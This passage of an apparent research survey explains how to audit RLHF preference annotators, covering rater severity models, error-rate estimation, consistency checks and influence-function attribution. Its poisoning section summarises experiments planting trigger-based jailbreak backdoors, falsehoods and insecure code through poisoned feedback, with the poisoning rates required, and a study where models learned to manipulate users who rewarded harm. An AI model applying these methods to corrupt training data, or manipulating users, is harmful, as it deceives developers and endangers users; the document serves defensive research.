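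*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) explains why demographic data can seem more informative than it is. The study trained Llama 3 8B to predict each person's ratings in five combined datasets, in which 2,614 people had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. Giving the model the annotator's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions somewhat, but giving it an anonymous annotator ID improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID brought little further gain. Demographics were almost useless for predicting ratings by people who were not in the training data.

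The gains came mainly from annotators with a unique combination of attributes. If only one person in the data is a 40-to-44-year-old Hispanic woman with a college degree, that description identifies her, and the model learns about her rather than about people like her. The annotators were rating single texts, but the same thing can happen in a preference dataset where one language or country has only a few annotators.

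A real difference between groups of annotators should appear in separate samples of people from the group. *Who and What?* (2026), a study of variation in judgements of harmful language, divided annotators into two halves and looked for effects in each. An effect linking annotators from Egypt with the number of abusive words in a text appeared in only one half. An investigator can run the same check by randomly splitting the members of a suspected group, rather than their individual judgements, into two halves.

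Demographic groups are still useful for deciding where to look, and they sometimes matter more when the content concerns the group itself. But a developer who drops a country's annotators because of a five-point difference will remove many people who favour flattery less than the remaining annotators do.

### Strict and lenient raters

Groups of annotators can also differ in how freely they criticise. This has little effect on preference pairs, because the same person judges both responses, but it can badly distort data made up of separate ratings of single answers, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in the GPT-4o update.

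Psychometrics has a standard model for this problem, the many-facet Rasch model. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to human and AI ratings of summaries on a five-point scale:

ln [P(c + 1) / P(c)] = quality − severity − difficulty of the criterion − threshold for c.

The left side is the log-odds of giving the next rating up instead of rating c. Severity is a number for each rater, and a higher one means a stricter person. If there is only one criterion and the choice is between thumbs-up and thumbs-down, the formula reduces to

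logit P(thumbs-up) = quality − severity.

In an invented example, flattering and plain responses are equally good, with a quality of 1. Lenient users (severity −1) give a thumbs-up 88% of the time, and strict users (severity 1) give one 50% of the time. The lenient users mostly ask for personal advice, where the model tends to flatter, so they rate 80% of the flattering responses and 20% of the plain ones.

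| | Ratings from lenient users | Ratings from strict users | Thumbs-up overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering responses | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Plain responses | 20% | 80% | 58% |

A reward signal fitted to these ratings without accounting for who gave them would favour flattery, even though neither group of raters does. The signal could be distorted in the same way if speakers of one language use thumbs-down more freely, since responses in that language would look worse than they are.

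Had each user compared a flattering response with a plain one, severity would have cancelled out:

(quality of A − severity) − (quality of B − severity) = quality of A − quality of B.

An annotator effect doesn't cancel in this way, so the analysis needs separate terms for an annotator's severity and their preference for flattery. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) adds that raters of very different severity should be expected to give the same comment different ratings. Disagreement alone is therefore not a sign of poor work, as long as each rater applies their own standard consistently.

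The Rasch model can estimate raters' severity only if the items they rate overlap. *Rating the Raters* (2026) assumes this overlap when it places comments, questions and raters on one scale. Users of a chat product usually rate only their own conversations, so low ratings could come from a strict user or from bad answers. The developer can address this by randomly giving each user some responses of each style and comparing each user's ratings across styles.

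Converting ratings into preference pairs offers the same protection only if one person rated both responses. If different people did, the difference between the ratings is quality of A − quality of B − (severity of A's rater − severity of B's rater), and a response may be "chosen" only because its rater was more lenient.

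## Telling careless, biased and malicious annotators apart

If the task, instructions and tools don't explain why an annotator's choices differ from their colleagues', the annotator may be careless, biased or malicious. Careless annotators click without reading, so they add noise and often contradict themselves when shown the same pair again. Biased annotators read carefully and choose consistently, but favour a feature the developer doesn't want to reward. Malicious annotators are trying to change the model, and they may label correctly except on rare inputs they have chosen.

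In a hypothetical example, four annotators each judge 1,000 pairs of responses. In 50 of these pairs, the user makes a harmful request, and one response complies while the other refuses. In each of these 50 pairs, most annotators prefer the refusal. The careless annotator guesses on 30% of all pairs. The biased annotator thinks a good assistant should do what it is told. The malicious annotator picks the compliant response in five of the 50 pairs, all on one obscure subject.

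| | Typical | Careless | Biased | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority on 950 ordinary pairs | 75% | 67.5% | 82% | 75% |
| Agreement on 50 harmful requests | 95% | 81.5% | 10% | 85.5% |
| Agreement overall | 76% | 68% | 78% | 76% |
| Same choice when a pair is repeated | 90% | 78% | 90% | 90% |

The biased annotator chose the compliant response to 45 of the 50 harmful requests, and the careless one did so for about nine. But a developer who ranked these annotators by overall agreement would dismiss the careless one and might reward the biased one.

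### What agreement can and cannot show

Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Correcting agreement scores for chance doesn't help identify the biased annotator if the interface randomises which response appears on the left. Chance agreement with the majority is then 50% for everyone, so the correction leaves the ranking unchanged, and the biased annotator still scores higher (0.57) than the typical one (0.52).

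An annotator with high agreement could still be a source of the unwanted behaviour, because the harmful preference may affect only a small part of their work or be shared by the colleagues they agree with.

Low agreement is equally poor evidence that an annotator caused a behaviour. Guessing pulls an annotator's choices towards a 50/50 split, which weakens a preference in the data but doesn't reverse it. The careless annotator still prefers refusals 81.5% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, their labels alone would produce a reward gap of 1.5 in favour of refusing, compared with 2.9 for the typical annotator's labels. If the finished model complies with harmful requests more often than it did before preference training, guessing is an unlikely cause.

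An annotator may also disagree with colleagues because the colleagues are rewarding the unwanted behaviour. In OpenAI's early summarisation project, for example, anyone who preferred human-written summaries to copied sentences would have had a low agreement score. Other annotators disagree more often because they receive harder pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which used real annotators, reports repeatedly finding pairs so ambiguous or subjective that even trained people could not confidently pick a winner.

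The three types can also overlap, and labels alone don't show an annotator's motives. A hurried annotator who always picks the longer response is careless, but their labels look like those of someone who sincerely likes long answers. Similarly, the malicious annotator's five choices could come from someone with unusual but honest views on that subject.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

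The Dawid-Skene model is the usual way to estimate annotators' reliability without knowing the correct answers. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) traces it to a 1979 method for working out patients' true responses from inconsistent records. The model assumes that each item has one correct answer and that each annotator has a confusion matrix, a table giving the probability that they choose each answer for each possible correct answer. It also assumes that, given the correct answer, annotators make their errors independently of one another.

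*DAiSEE* (2016), a project that collected labels for short videos, sets out the procedure in four steps:

1. Estimate the correct answer for each item from the annotators' votes, for example by taking the majority.
2. Compare each annotator's votes with these estimates to calculate their error rates.
3. Estimate the correct answers again, giving more weight to annotators with low error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error rates are low enough or the procedure reaches a set number of rounds.

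Step 3 can overturn a majority. Suppose two annotators who are right 60% of the time choose response A, and one who is right 90% of the time chooses B. If A is correct, the probability of these votes is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.036. If B is correct, it is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.144. If A and B were equally likely to be correct before the votes, the probability that B is correct is now 80%.

For preference pairs, what the confusion matrix can reveal depends on the categories the investigator chooses. If they are "left is better" and "right is better", the matrix can reveal a habit of clicking on one side but not a taste for flattery. If they are "the flattering response is better" and "the plain response is better", it can separate carelessness from bias, because someone who guesses makes errors in both directions, while someone who likes flattery mostly makes errors in its favour.

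This procedure works only if there is a correct answer to estimate. Suppose six of ten annotators prefer detailed answers and four prefer brief ones, and the responses are otherwise equally good. The majority always picks the detailed response, so step 2 gives the other four an error rate of 100%, mistaking a difference in taste for incompetence. The procedure also becomes overconfident because it counts the six votes as independent evidence when they all come from one shared taste.

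A shared bias causes a similar failure even when one response really is better. For example, the flattering response might be better in 60 of 100 pairs and worse in the other 40. Four annotators always choose flattery, and a fifth always chooses the better response. Step 1 takes the flattering response as correct in every pair, so the four biased annotators appear to be right 100% of the time and the accurate one 60% of the time. Step 3 then reduces the weight of the only reliable annotator's votes.

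Labels from a trusted source can give the procedure a better starting point. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human labels to set the initial error rates of two AI classifiers before combining their answers. For preference data, the trusted labelers must not share the bias under investigation.

The model is also bad at detecting annotators who are malicious only on rare inputs. It assumes that an annotator behaves consistently and that an item affects their answer only through its correct label, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains. Five deliberate errors in 1,000 pairs would therefore show up only as a rise of at most half a percentage point in the malicious annotator's average error rate.

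### Checking annotators against experts and against themselves

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks for a way to assess preference annotators without correct answers. In its model, an annotator judges each pair carefully with probability η and otherwise picks a response at random. Careful judgements follow the preferences of the population, so if 60% of people would choose response A, a careful annotator chooses A with 60% probability. The developer wants to know whether η is high, say 95% or more, or below a threshold such as 80%.

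The first method is to have an expert judge some of the same pairs. If the annotator's careful judgement favours A with probability p and the expert's favours A with probability q, they agree with probability

½ + 2η(p − ½)(q − ½).

When two responses are close in quality, even perfectly careful annotators agree barely more than 50% of the time, because each is almost equally likely to prefer either response.

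The second method is to show the annotator some pairs twice. The probability that they make the same choice is

½ + ½η(1 − δ),

where δ measures how unstable a careful annotator is. A careful annotator changes their answer with probability δ/2.

The formulas show how many pairs each check requires. The last column below gives the number needed to distinguish an annotator who is always careful from one who is careful 80% of the time, with a four-in-five chance of success at the usual 5% significance threshold.

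| Check | Agreement if always careful | Agreement if careful on 80% | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, clear pairs (p = q = 95%) | 90.5% | 82.4% | about 120 |
| Expert, close pairs (p = q = 60%) | 52.0% | 51.6% | over 120,000 |
| Repeated pairs, δ = 0.1 | 95% | 86% | about 65 |
| Repeated pairs, δ = 0.5 | 75% | 70% | about 600 |

Liu and colleagues used four public datasets to find out how closely matched the responses in real pairs are. They estimated preference probabilities with reward models for PKU-SafeRLHF and Skywork, from human ratings for HelpSteer, and from GPT-4's ratings for UltraFeedback. They calculated the lowest error that any expert check could achieve, even one that knew the true probabilities. On every dataset except Skywork, experts would have to check 100 to 500 pairs per annotator to reach a reasonable error rate. Skywork needed far fewer because most of its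 pairs have a clear winner. If an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week, a weekly check would cover a few hundred of them. The researchers point out that a company with that much expert time could have the experts do the labelling.

Repeated pairs did better over a wide range of sample sizes, especially on PKU-SafeRLHF, where most pairs are close. But this result comes from simulated annotators who followed the formula above, not from real people judging pairs twice.

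The advantage of repeating pairs also depends on why a pair is close. If 60% of people firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B, each person will repeat their choice, as the formula assumes. If everyone wavers and chooses A six times out of ten, a careful person matches their own earlier choice only 52% of the time, so repeating pairs works no better than using an expert. The survey mentioned earlier reported a study in which real annotators were inconsistent about 25% of the time. If they were all careful, δ would be 0.5, as in the last row of the table.

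Self-consistency measures how careful annotators are, but not whether their preferences are biased. The biased annotator in the opening example passes as easily as the typical one. Most AI judges run with fixed settings would pass too, although the Skywork developers found strong biases that differed from one model to another. The two responses should swap sides when the pair is shown again, because otherwise someone who always clicks on the left will look perfectly consistent.

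Liu and colleagues also find that pay that rises steadily with the score on these checks gets closer to the ideal result than a fixed bonus for passing. In their model, annotators choose only how careful to be. Real annotators could also earn the money by following an easily repeated rule, such as choosing the longer response, which would replace noise with bias.

### Why the final model is a poor test of one annotator

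Liu and colleagues argue that it is nearly impossible to judge annotators by the quality of the model they help to train. Developers pool each person's labels with everyone else's and often with AI-generated data, then evaluate the model on dozens of measures. The results arrive late, and nobody knows exactly how they depend on the quality of the labels.

One person's carelessness also has little effect. Suppose 200 annotators do equal amounts of work and each choose the better response 75% of the time. If one of them starts guessing on every pair, the overall rate falls from 75% to 74.9%. Ordinary variation between training runs could easily hide the effect of this change.

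A bad annotator can also do serious damage that doesn't show up in tests of general ability. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on simulated user feedback that rewarded false statements. When they put such examples directly into the training data, the model chose the target falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice tests, while its score on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning fell from 63.2% to 62.9%.

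### How much poisoned feedback it takes

Researchers call deliberately misleading training data "poisoned". The experiments below simulated malicious annotators or users, mostly by altering existing datasets, so they show what such people could do but not how often anyone has done it.

In an early experiment, *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) changed some of Anthropic's harmlessness data so that the harmful response won on prompts with a rare marker. With 0.5% of the pairs altered, a reward model's accuracy fell from 73% to about 43% on prompts with the marker but stayed at about 74% on ordinary prompts. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) likewise found that poisoned reward models performed about as well as clean ones on clean preference pairs.

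The final language model was harder to corrupt. Rando and Tramèr had to alter about 5% of the pairs before it reliably misbehaved on prompts with the marker, or 3% if they trained for longer or targeted a single topic. They suspect that RLHF resists small amounts of poison because it already has to work despite disagreement between honest annotators. *RLHFPoison* (2023) tried to make a model's answers longer. Poisoning 1% of the labels did not lengthen them, and at least 3% was necessary.

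*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found something similar under DPO after poisoning 10% of the preference pairs. The models learned to favour the poisoned responses over the alternatives, but this preference carried over only partly to the answers they wrote. This may be because DPO rewards raising the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's, which can happen without the chosen response becoming likely. The amount of poisoning needed varies, though. *SAFER* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which 0.5% was enough to plant a harmful behaviour through DPO.

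The number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share. When Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 examples that rewarded false financial news with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false headline in 73% of multiple-choice tests, up from 34% before training. They suggest that the ordinary examples did little to offset the poisoned ones because they concerned other subjects. In the earlier flattery example, however, the other annotators judged the same kind of pair and diluted the bias. If only one annotator judges pairs on an obscure subject, all the evidence about it comes from that person.

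Multiple-choice tests probably exaggerate the danger. In open-ended answers about false news or invented creatures, the model mostly reverted to what it had learned before. Even when half of 10,000 examples were poisoned, it gave the false answer only 16% of the time. Insecure code was an exception, appearing in 60% of open-ended solutions when 200 of 2,000 examples were poisoned. Most of these results come from a training method that uses single ratings. Hillel and colleagues call the effects under DPO comparable, but their figures are much lower, at 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open-ended ones.

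Similar harm can occur without malice. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) used simulated users, some of whom gave high ratings to harmful responses. Even when these users were a very small fraction of the population, training could produce a model that manipulated them specifically. An investigator who finds harmful behaviour limited to a narrow group of users therefore shouldn't assume that somebody caused it deliberately.

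### Defences, and what they reveal about the source

Most defences try to protect the model without identifying anyone. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) starts from the fact that, in a simplified version of DPO, swapping the winner and loser of a pair shifts the training update by a fixed amount that depends on how different the two responses are. Its defence ranks the pairs by this amount and removes or down-weights those at the top.

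One defence ranks preference pairs by their potential effect and removes those at the top. Its developers tested it with 30% of the labels flipped, which they call a severe stress test. When the flips were concentrated on the top-ranked pairs, removing those pairs cut the model's distance to a cleanly trained one (measured by KL divergence) from 0.155 to 0.018. Against a more targeted attack, the best version of the defence produced a model only 9% closer to the cleanly trained one than a comparable method that kept all the data. With fewer flipped labels, the defence could do more harm than the attack, because it also discards honest judgements. These results come mainly from very simple models. The ranking doesn't help with diagnosis, because a pair's position is the same whichever response the annotator chose.

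Poisoned preference pairs have proved difficult to detect. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) studied reward models for image generators and tested detectors that looked for pairs with unusual rewards. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean pairs, the detectors caught at most 8.6% of the poisoned ones, compared with 5% for flagging pairs at random. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) also reports that existing defences were of limited use against flipped labels in earlier experiments.

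Changes to how the developer collects judgements may help more. Rando and Tramèr assumed no quality checks and that the person who wrote a prompt also judged the responses, as in the Anthropic data. They note that having someone else judge the responses would make the process more robust, though they didn't test this. It would also give the investigator an independent judgement to compare with the first.

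Random checks are unlikely to expose malice on rare inputs. An expert who reviews 100 of the malicious annotator's 1,000 pairs has a 59% chance of seeing none of the five deliberate errors, and a single one would look like an ordinary mistake. A more efficient method is to start from the prompts on which the finished model misbehaves, find the preference pairs most like them, and have other people judge those pairs again. If one annotator made most of the original choices and the new judges disagree with them, that person's labels are a plausible cause, even if the annotator's overall agreement is excellent.

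## Estimating each annotator's influence from training gradients

Comparing annotators' choices shows who favours a behaviour, but not how much their judgements changed the model. A judgement has little effect if thousands of others agree with it, and more if it is one of the few on its subject. Influence functions estimate, without retraining, how much a chosen measure of behaviour would change if one preference pair had counted slightly more in training. This estimate is the pair's attribution score, and an investigator can add up the scores of all the pairs that one annotator judged.

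### The formula, term by term

Training a reward model means finding the parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) that minimise the average loss over n preference pairs. If pair i gets a little extra weight, the best parameters shift slightly, and so does any quantity f that depends on them. The influence of the pair is the rate of that change:

influence of pair i on f = −(gradient of f) · (Hessian)⁻¹ · (gradient of pair i's loss).

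It is easiest to read the formula from right to left. The gradient of the pair's loss has one entry per parameter, giving the rate at which the loss on that pair rises as the parameter increases. Under the Bradley-Terry model it equals

−(1 − p) × [gradient of r(chosen) − gradient of r(rejected)],

where p is the probability that the reward model gives to the annotator's choice. A pair that the model already predicts confidently therefore exerts little pull.

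The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It measures how quickly the fit to the whole dataset worsens as the parameters move away from their best values. Multiplying the pair's gradient by the inverse Hessian, with the minus sign, gives the shift in the parameters. This shift is small in directions that would raise the loss on many other pairs and large in directions that would raise it on few. Multiplying the shift by the gradient of f gives the change in behaviour. The minus sign is needed because training lowers the loss, so extra weight on a pair moves the parameters against its gradient.

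The quantity f has to vary smoothly with the parameters, so it can't be a simple count of flattering responses. It could be the average reward gap between flattering and plain versions of the same responses, or the loss on a validation set of pairs that were kept out of training and have the plain response as the chosen one. That loss rises as the model comes to favour flattery.

In the earlier example, the pooled annotators chose flattery 54% of the time. That example needs only one parameter, the reward gap, so the Hessian is a single number, 0.54 × 0.46 = 0.248.

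| Annotator's choice | Gradient of the loss | Influence on the reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering response | −0.46 | 0.46 / 0.248 = +1.85 |
| Plain response | +0.54 | −0.54 / 0.248 = −2.17 |

Removing a pair from training amounts to lowering its weight by 1/n. Removing a set S of pairs therefore changes f by about

−(1/n) × (sum of the influences of the pairs in S).

Suppose there are 10,000 pairs, and the biased tenth of the annotators judged 1,000 of them, choosing flattery 900 times. The influences of those 1,000 pairs add up to 900 × 1.85 − 100 × 2.17, or about 1,450, so the formula predicts that removing them would lower the reward gap by 0.145. The true reduction is 0.160, because the remaining annotators are indifferent to flattery, so the gap would return to zero.

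If every annotator instead chooses flattery 54% of the time, each one's influences over 100 pairs add up to 54 × 1.85 − 46 × 2.17, which is zero apart from rounding. That prediction is correct, but it means that adding up influence by annotator cannot detect a shared bias, just as votes alone could not determine the shared part of the bias in the model of Ferrara and colleagues. A sum also depends on the rest of the pool. In the first case, the indifferent annotators have negative sums because their 50% rate pulls the pool's rate down to 54%.

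### Making the calculation affordable

The Hessian has a row and a column for every trained parameter. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) built reward models from Llama-3-8B with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added parameters. That set still had about 42 million parameters, so the full Hessian would have had about 1.8 quadrillion entries.

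They used an approximation called DataInf. It starts by treating the Hessian as an average, over the training pairs, of a simple matrix built from each pair's gradient v, with a small constant λ added to keep the matrix invertible. Inverting that average is infeasible, but each pair's own matrix has an inverse that anyone can write down. DataInf averages those inverses instead:

(Hessian)⁻¹ ≈ average over pairs of (1/λ) × [I − v vᵀ / (λ + v · v)],

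where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The whole calculation then needs only dot products between gradients. The cost is an error that may increase with the size of the model, since its worst-case bound grows with the square of the number of parameters in a layer. Exact influences are infeasible to compute for a large language model, so the researchers judged the approximation by whether it found biased labels.

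Storage was the other obstacle, because each gradient took up 160 MB and 100,000 of them would have filled 15.6 terabytes. Min and colleagues rearranged the entries of each gradient, multiplied each entry by a random +1 or −1, and summed the results within 65,536 equal-sized bins. They used the same arrangement and signs for every gradient, so in a dot product the products of matching entries still add up, while the other products tend to cancel. This reduced each gradient to 256 KB and the whole set to 24.4 GB. For 100,000 pairs, computing and compressing the gradients took 11.1 hours, and computing the influences took another 92 seconds. DataInf without compression took 28.8 hours.

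An investigator can also reuse the stored gradients. Testing for padding after testing for flattery requires new gradients only for the new validation set.

### Finding biased labels in Anthropic's data

Min and colleagues tested the method on the helpfulness part of Anthropic's public dataset, using 15,000 pairs per experiment. They simulated biased annotators by flipping some of the labels that real annotators had given. For length bias, they picked a fifth of the pairs at random and flipped the label wherever the shorter response had been chosen. For sycophancy bias, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored every response for sycophancy from 1 to 5, and the researchers flipped the label wherever the chosen response was less sycophantic than the rejected one by under 1.5 points.

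The validation pairs had the opposite tendency, with shorter or less sycophantic responses chosen. Since f was the loss on these pairs, a high positive influence meant that a training pair pushed the reward model away from such responses. The main measure of success was the AUC, the probability that a random flipped pair ranks above a random unflipped one (0.5 for guessing).

| | Length | Sycophancy |
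|---|---|---|
| Labels flipped | 6.56% | 4.17% |
| Validation pairs | 2,629 | 171 |
| AUC of influence scores | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| AUC of the best alternative score | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Unflipped pairs flagged when the threshold catches 80% of flipped ones | 34% | 51% |
| Share of flagged pairs that were flipped, at that threshold | 14% | 6% |

The alternative scores came from the reward model's confidence in each label and from the distance between a pair's activations and those of the validation pairs. Influence scores also detected more flipped labels than GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro at the same false positive rate.

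The last row, which is derived from the others, shows that a high score is only weak evidence that a particular pair was flipped. Flipped labels are rare, so even a good ranking produces mostly false alarms, although some of these may be genuine biases that were in the data before the researchers changed it. A simpler method also had an advantage in the length experiment. The chosen response is longer in every flipped pair, so a word count would have flagged them all, but it would also have flagged every unaltered pair in which the annotator preferred the longer response. Influence functions are more useful when the behaviour is easier to illustrate with examples than to measure in every pair.

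The result depends largely on which validation examples are used. When the researchers used pairs in which the longer response had been chosen, the AUC for length bias fell to 0.202, meaning the ranking was close to the reverse of the correct one. When they used pairs in which the concise response had been chosen, but took them from HelpSteer2, a dataset with more varied prompts and responses from a newer model, the AUC was 0.620. The number of pairs mattered less, since performance levelled off at about 50 validation pairs for length and 100 for sycophancy. An investigator is therefore better off having trusted people judge a hundred pairs from the suspect dataset than using thousands from another dataset.

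Min and colleagues then trained on the original labels and selected the 100 pairs with the most harmful influence. Four people, including two of the paper's authors, judged these pairs and 100 random ones without seeing the original labels. A pair counted as mislabelled if they preferred the response the original annotator had rejected.

| Pairs | Mislabelled | Correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length: top 100 | 47 | 38 | 15 |
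| Length: random 100 | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Sycophancy: top 100 | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Sycophancy: random 100 | 33 | 59 | 8 |

This is the study's best evidence about real annotators, and it supports the ranking for both features. It doesn't show that a liking for length or flattery caused the doubtful labels, because careless clicks and factual mistakes would also count as mislabelled. The researchers also didn't link the labels to the annotators who supplied them, so 47 doubtful choices could have come from any number of annotators between one and 47.

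Reversing the highest-ranked labels in the artificially biased data and retraining raised accuracy on the concise validation pairs by up to 14 percentage points. The test was partly circular, though, because the same pairs had been used to choose which labels to reverse.

### Alice and Bob

In a second experiment, Min and colleagues used influence scores to work out how one simulated annotator's standards differed from a simulated expert's. The responses came from HelpSteer2, where people had rated each one for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Alice, the expert, chose the response with the higher weighted total of these ratings. Her weights were 1.04, 0.46, 0.47 and −0.33, so she penalised verbosity. Bob, the other annotator, used different weights. In one of his five versions they were 1.1, 1, 3.1 and 3, so he rewarded complexity and verbosity far more than correctness.

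Bob labelled 8,218 training pairs and Alice labelled just over 400 validation pairs. The researchers trained a reward model on Bob's labels and calculated each label's influence on the model's loss on Alice's labels. They split Bob's labels at the median influence, fitted a classifier to find which combination of the four ratings best separated the helpful half from the harmful half, and used that combination as Bob's new set of weights.

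Bob had initially agreed with Alice on about 73% of his pairs. The new weights raised this agreement by 15.8% and the reward model's accuracy by 2.2%. Two simpler methods, which measured how close Bob's pairs were to Alice's in the model's activations, reduced the agreement.

A vendor could use the same approach to tell an annotator that they give too much credit for long answers, which is more useful than telling them that their agreement is low. The experiment made this easy, though, because Alice and Bob saw identical ratings and differed only in how they weighted them. Real people may disagree about whether an answer is correct as well. There was also only one Bob at a time, so the method never had to pick a biased annotator out of a group. Neither this experiment nor the one on Anthropic's data identified a real annotator as the source of a behaviour.

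### Adding up influence by annotator

Extending the method to annotators requires no new mathematics. The investigator computes one score per pair and adds up the scores for each annotator ID. In this invented example, a positive influence means that the label pushes the model towards the unwanted behaviour:

| | Annotator J | Annotator K |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 2,000 | 100 |
| Mean influence per label | 0.01 | 0.15 |
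| Total influence | 20 | 15 |
| Predicted change in f if removed (n = 50,000) | −0.0004 | −0.0003 |

J contributes more to the behaviour overall but less per label than K. A developer who wants to change the model while discarding little data should start with K, because removing K's labels achieves three-quarters as much as removing J's and loses a twentieth of the data. Both predicted changes are tiny, so if the behaviour is strong, neither annotator explains much of it.

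The total is a prediction about these particular labels, and chance makes it a less certain guide to what the annotator tends to do. If the influences of single labels have a standard deviation of 0.5, the total of 2,000 typical labels would have a standard deviation of about 22, and the total of 100 would have one of about 5. J's total of 20 is therefore unremarkable, while K's 15 is three standard deviations from zero. With hundreds of annotators to check, K's result would still need the corrections for multiple testing described earlier.

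Combining the scores of many pairs can reveal an annotator's errors even when each score is weak evidence by itself. At the threshold in the length experiment, the detector flagged 80% of flipped pairs and 34% of unflipped pairs. If a fifth of one annotator's labels had the same kind of error, it would flag about 43% of their pairs. Over 200 pairs, that is 2.8 standard errors above 34%. This calculation assumes that the detector works equally well for every annotator, which nobody has tested on real annotators' pairs.

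A large total can also reflect the type of prompt an annotator received. If peers labelled the same pairs, the investigator can correct for this by subtracting the average influence of their labels on each pair. For any pair, the influence of choosing response A exceeds that of choosing B by a fixed amount, about 4.0 in the one-parameter example. After the subtraction, an annotator who chooses flattery 20 percentage points more often than peers therefore averages 0.2 × 4.0 = 0.8 per pair, whatever mix of pairs they received.

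The developer can also add up the same scores by vendor, instruction version or week with almost no extra computation. Weekly totals could reveal the shifts in one person's judgement that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn of, which a six-month total might hide. If several people voted on a pair and the developer trained only on the majority label, the pair has one gradient for all of them. Training on every vote, each weighted by 1 divided by the number of votes on that pair, gives each person a separate gradient.

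### When the sum misjudges a large group

The formula extrapolates from a very small change in weight to complete removal. One pair among thousands is close enough to a very small change, but a vendor that supplied a quarter of the data is not. The error is easy to see in the flattery example, where the biased annotators choose flattery 90% of the time and everyone else 50%:

| Share of pairs from biased annotators | Predicted fall in the reward gap | Actual fall |
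|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.145 | 0.160 |
| 25% | 0.313 | 0.405 |
| 50% | 0.476 | 0.847 |

The prediction is too small because it uses the curvature of the full dataset. Removing a group also removes its contribution to the curvature, so the parameters move further than the formula predicts. With a tenth of the pairs gone, the remaining data have 90% of the original curvature, so the corrected prediction is 0.145 / 0.9 = 0.161, which almost exactly matches the actual value. This correction, called a one-step Newton approximation, takes a lot of computation for a large model because each group needs its own inverse Hessian.

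Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, compared the predicted and actual effects of removing groups of training examples on five real datasets, including spam detection and hospital readmissions. They constructed up to 1,700 groups per dataset, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples, and retrained a simple classifier without each group. The predictions were often far off in size, usually too low, but they ranked the groups well, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99.

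When f was the loss on a test example, however, the predictions did not reliably underestimate the effect of removing groups whose removal would lower the loss. An investigator who uses a validation loss to find harmful annotators is looking for such groups, and so can't treat the predicted effect as a minimum. Koh and colleagues recommend using a measure with little curvature of its own where possible, which favours the reward gap over the loss.

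Koh and colleagues also proved that the good ranking is not guaranteed. In constructed datasets, the predicted and more accurate estimates of a group's effect could be unrelated or even have opposite signs. Near-duplicate labels are one cause. If 500 annotators' labels all train the model toward the same preference, each annotator has a small influence because removing one person's labels changes almost nothing, but removing everyone's could change the model completely. These results all concern simple models whose loss has a single minimum, and they leave open whether the same holds for neural networks.

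The same paper applied the method to real crowd workers, who wrote examples rather than judging preferences. It used MultiNLI, the dataset on which Geva and colleagues had tried to recognise annotators from their writing. Koh and colleagues calculated each of the 380 workers' influence on test loss, then retrained the classifier without each worker in turn. The predicted and actual effects of removing a worker had rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.86. This experiment is close to what is needed for a preference dataset, but the classifier was weak, with 50.4% accuracy on a task with three possible answers.

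The number of examples a worker wrote did not predict their influence. Workers who improved the model on some genres, such as fiction, tended to make it worse on others, such as travel writing and government documents, even when they had contributed about equally to each. A preference annotator might likewise make a model more flattering about users' poems and less flattering about their code. These effects could cancel out in a validation set that mixed the two.

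Results were different for a medical dataset labelled by 28 automatic rules, which are closer to AI judges than to people. A rule's influence rose with the number of examples it labelled, but not with its accuracy. This is partly because each rule could give only one of the two possible labels, so removing a rule that labelled many examples changed the balance between the labels.

### Gradient similarity

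A cheaper family of methods leaves out the Hessian. Each training step moves the parameters against the gradient of the examples in it, so a step on a training example z changes the loss on a validation example z′ by about

−(learning rate) × (gradient for z′) · (gradient for z).

If the loss gradients for examples z and z′ point the same way, training on z lowers the loss on z′. Summing the dot products of these gradients over checkpoints estimates how training on z affected the loss on z′, whereas an influence function estimates how that loss would change if z's weight changed at the end of training.

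Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) adapted this idea in *LESS* to choose instruction-tuning examples that teach a particular skill. They trained on a random 5% of the data and saved a checkpoint after each of four passes. At each checkpoint, they computed each example's gradient for the LoRA parameters and compressed it to 8,192 numbers. They ranked about 270,000 examples by how similar their gradients were to those of a few examples of the skill. Training on the top 5% often gave better results than training on everything. The data were example responses, so the result isn't direct evidence about preference annotators.

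LESS changes the basic formula in two ways. It replaces the training gradient with the step Adam, the usual training algorithm, would take, since Adam rescales each parameter's step according to earlier gradients. It also measures the angle between the two vectors, ignoring their lengths. Xia and colleagues did this because the gradient of a response is an average over its tokens and tends to be smaller for longer responses. Without the correction, the ranking heavily favoured short examples.

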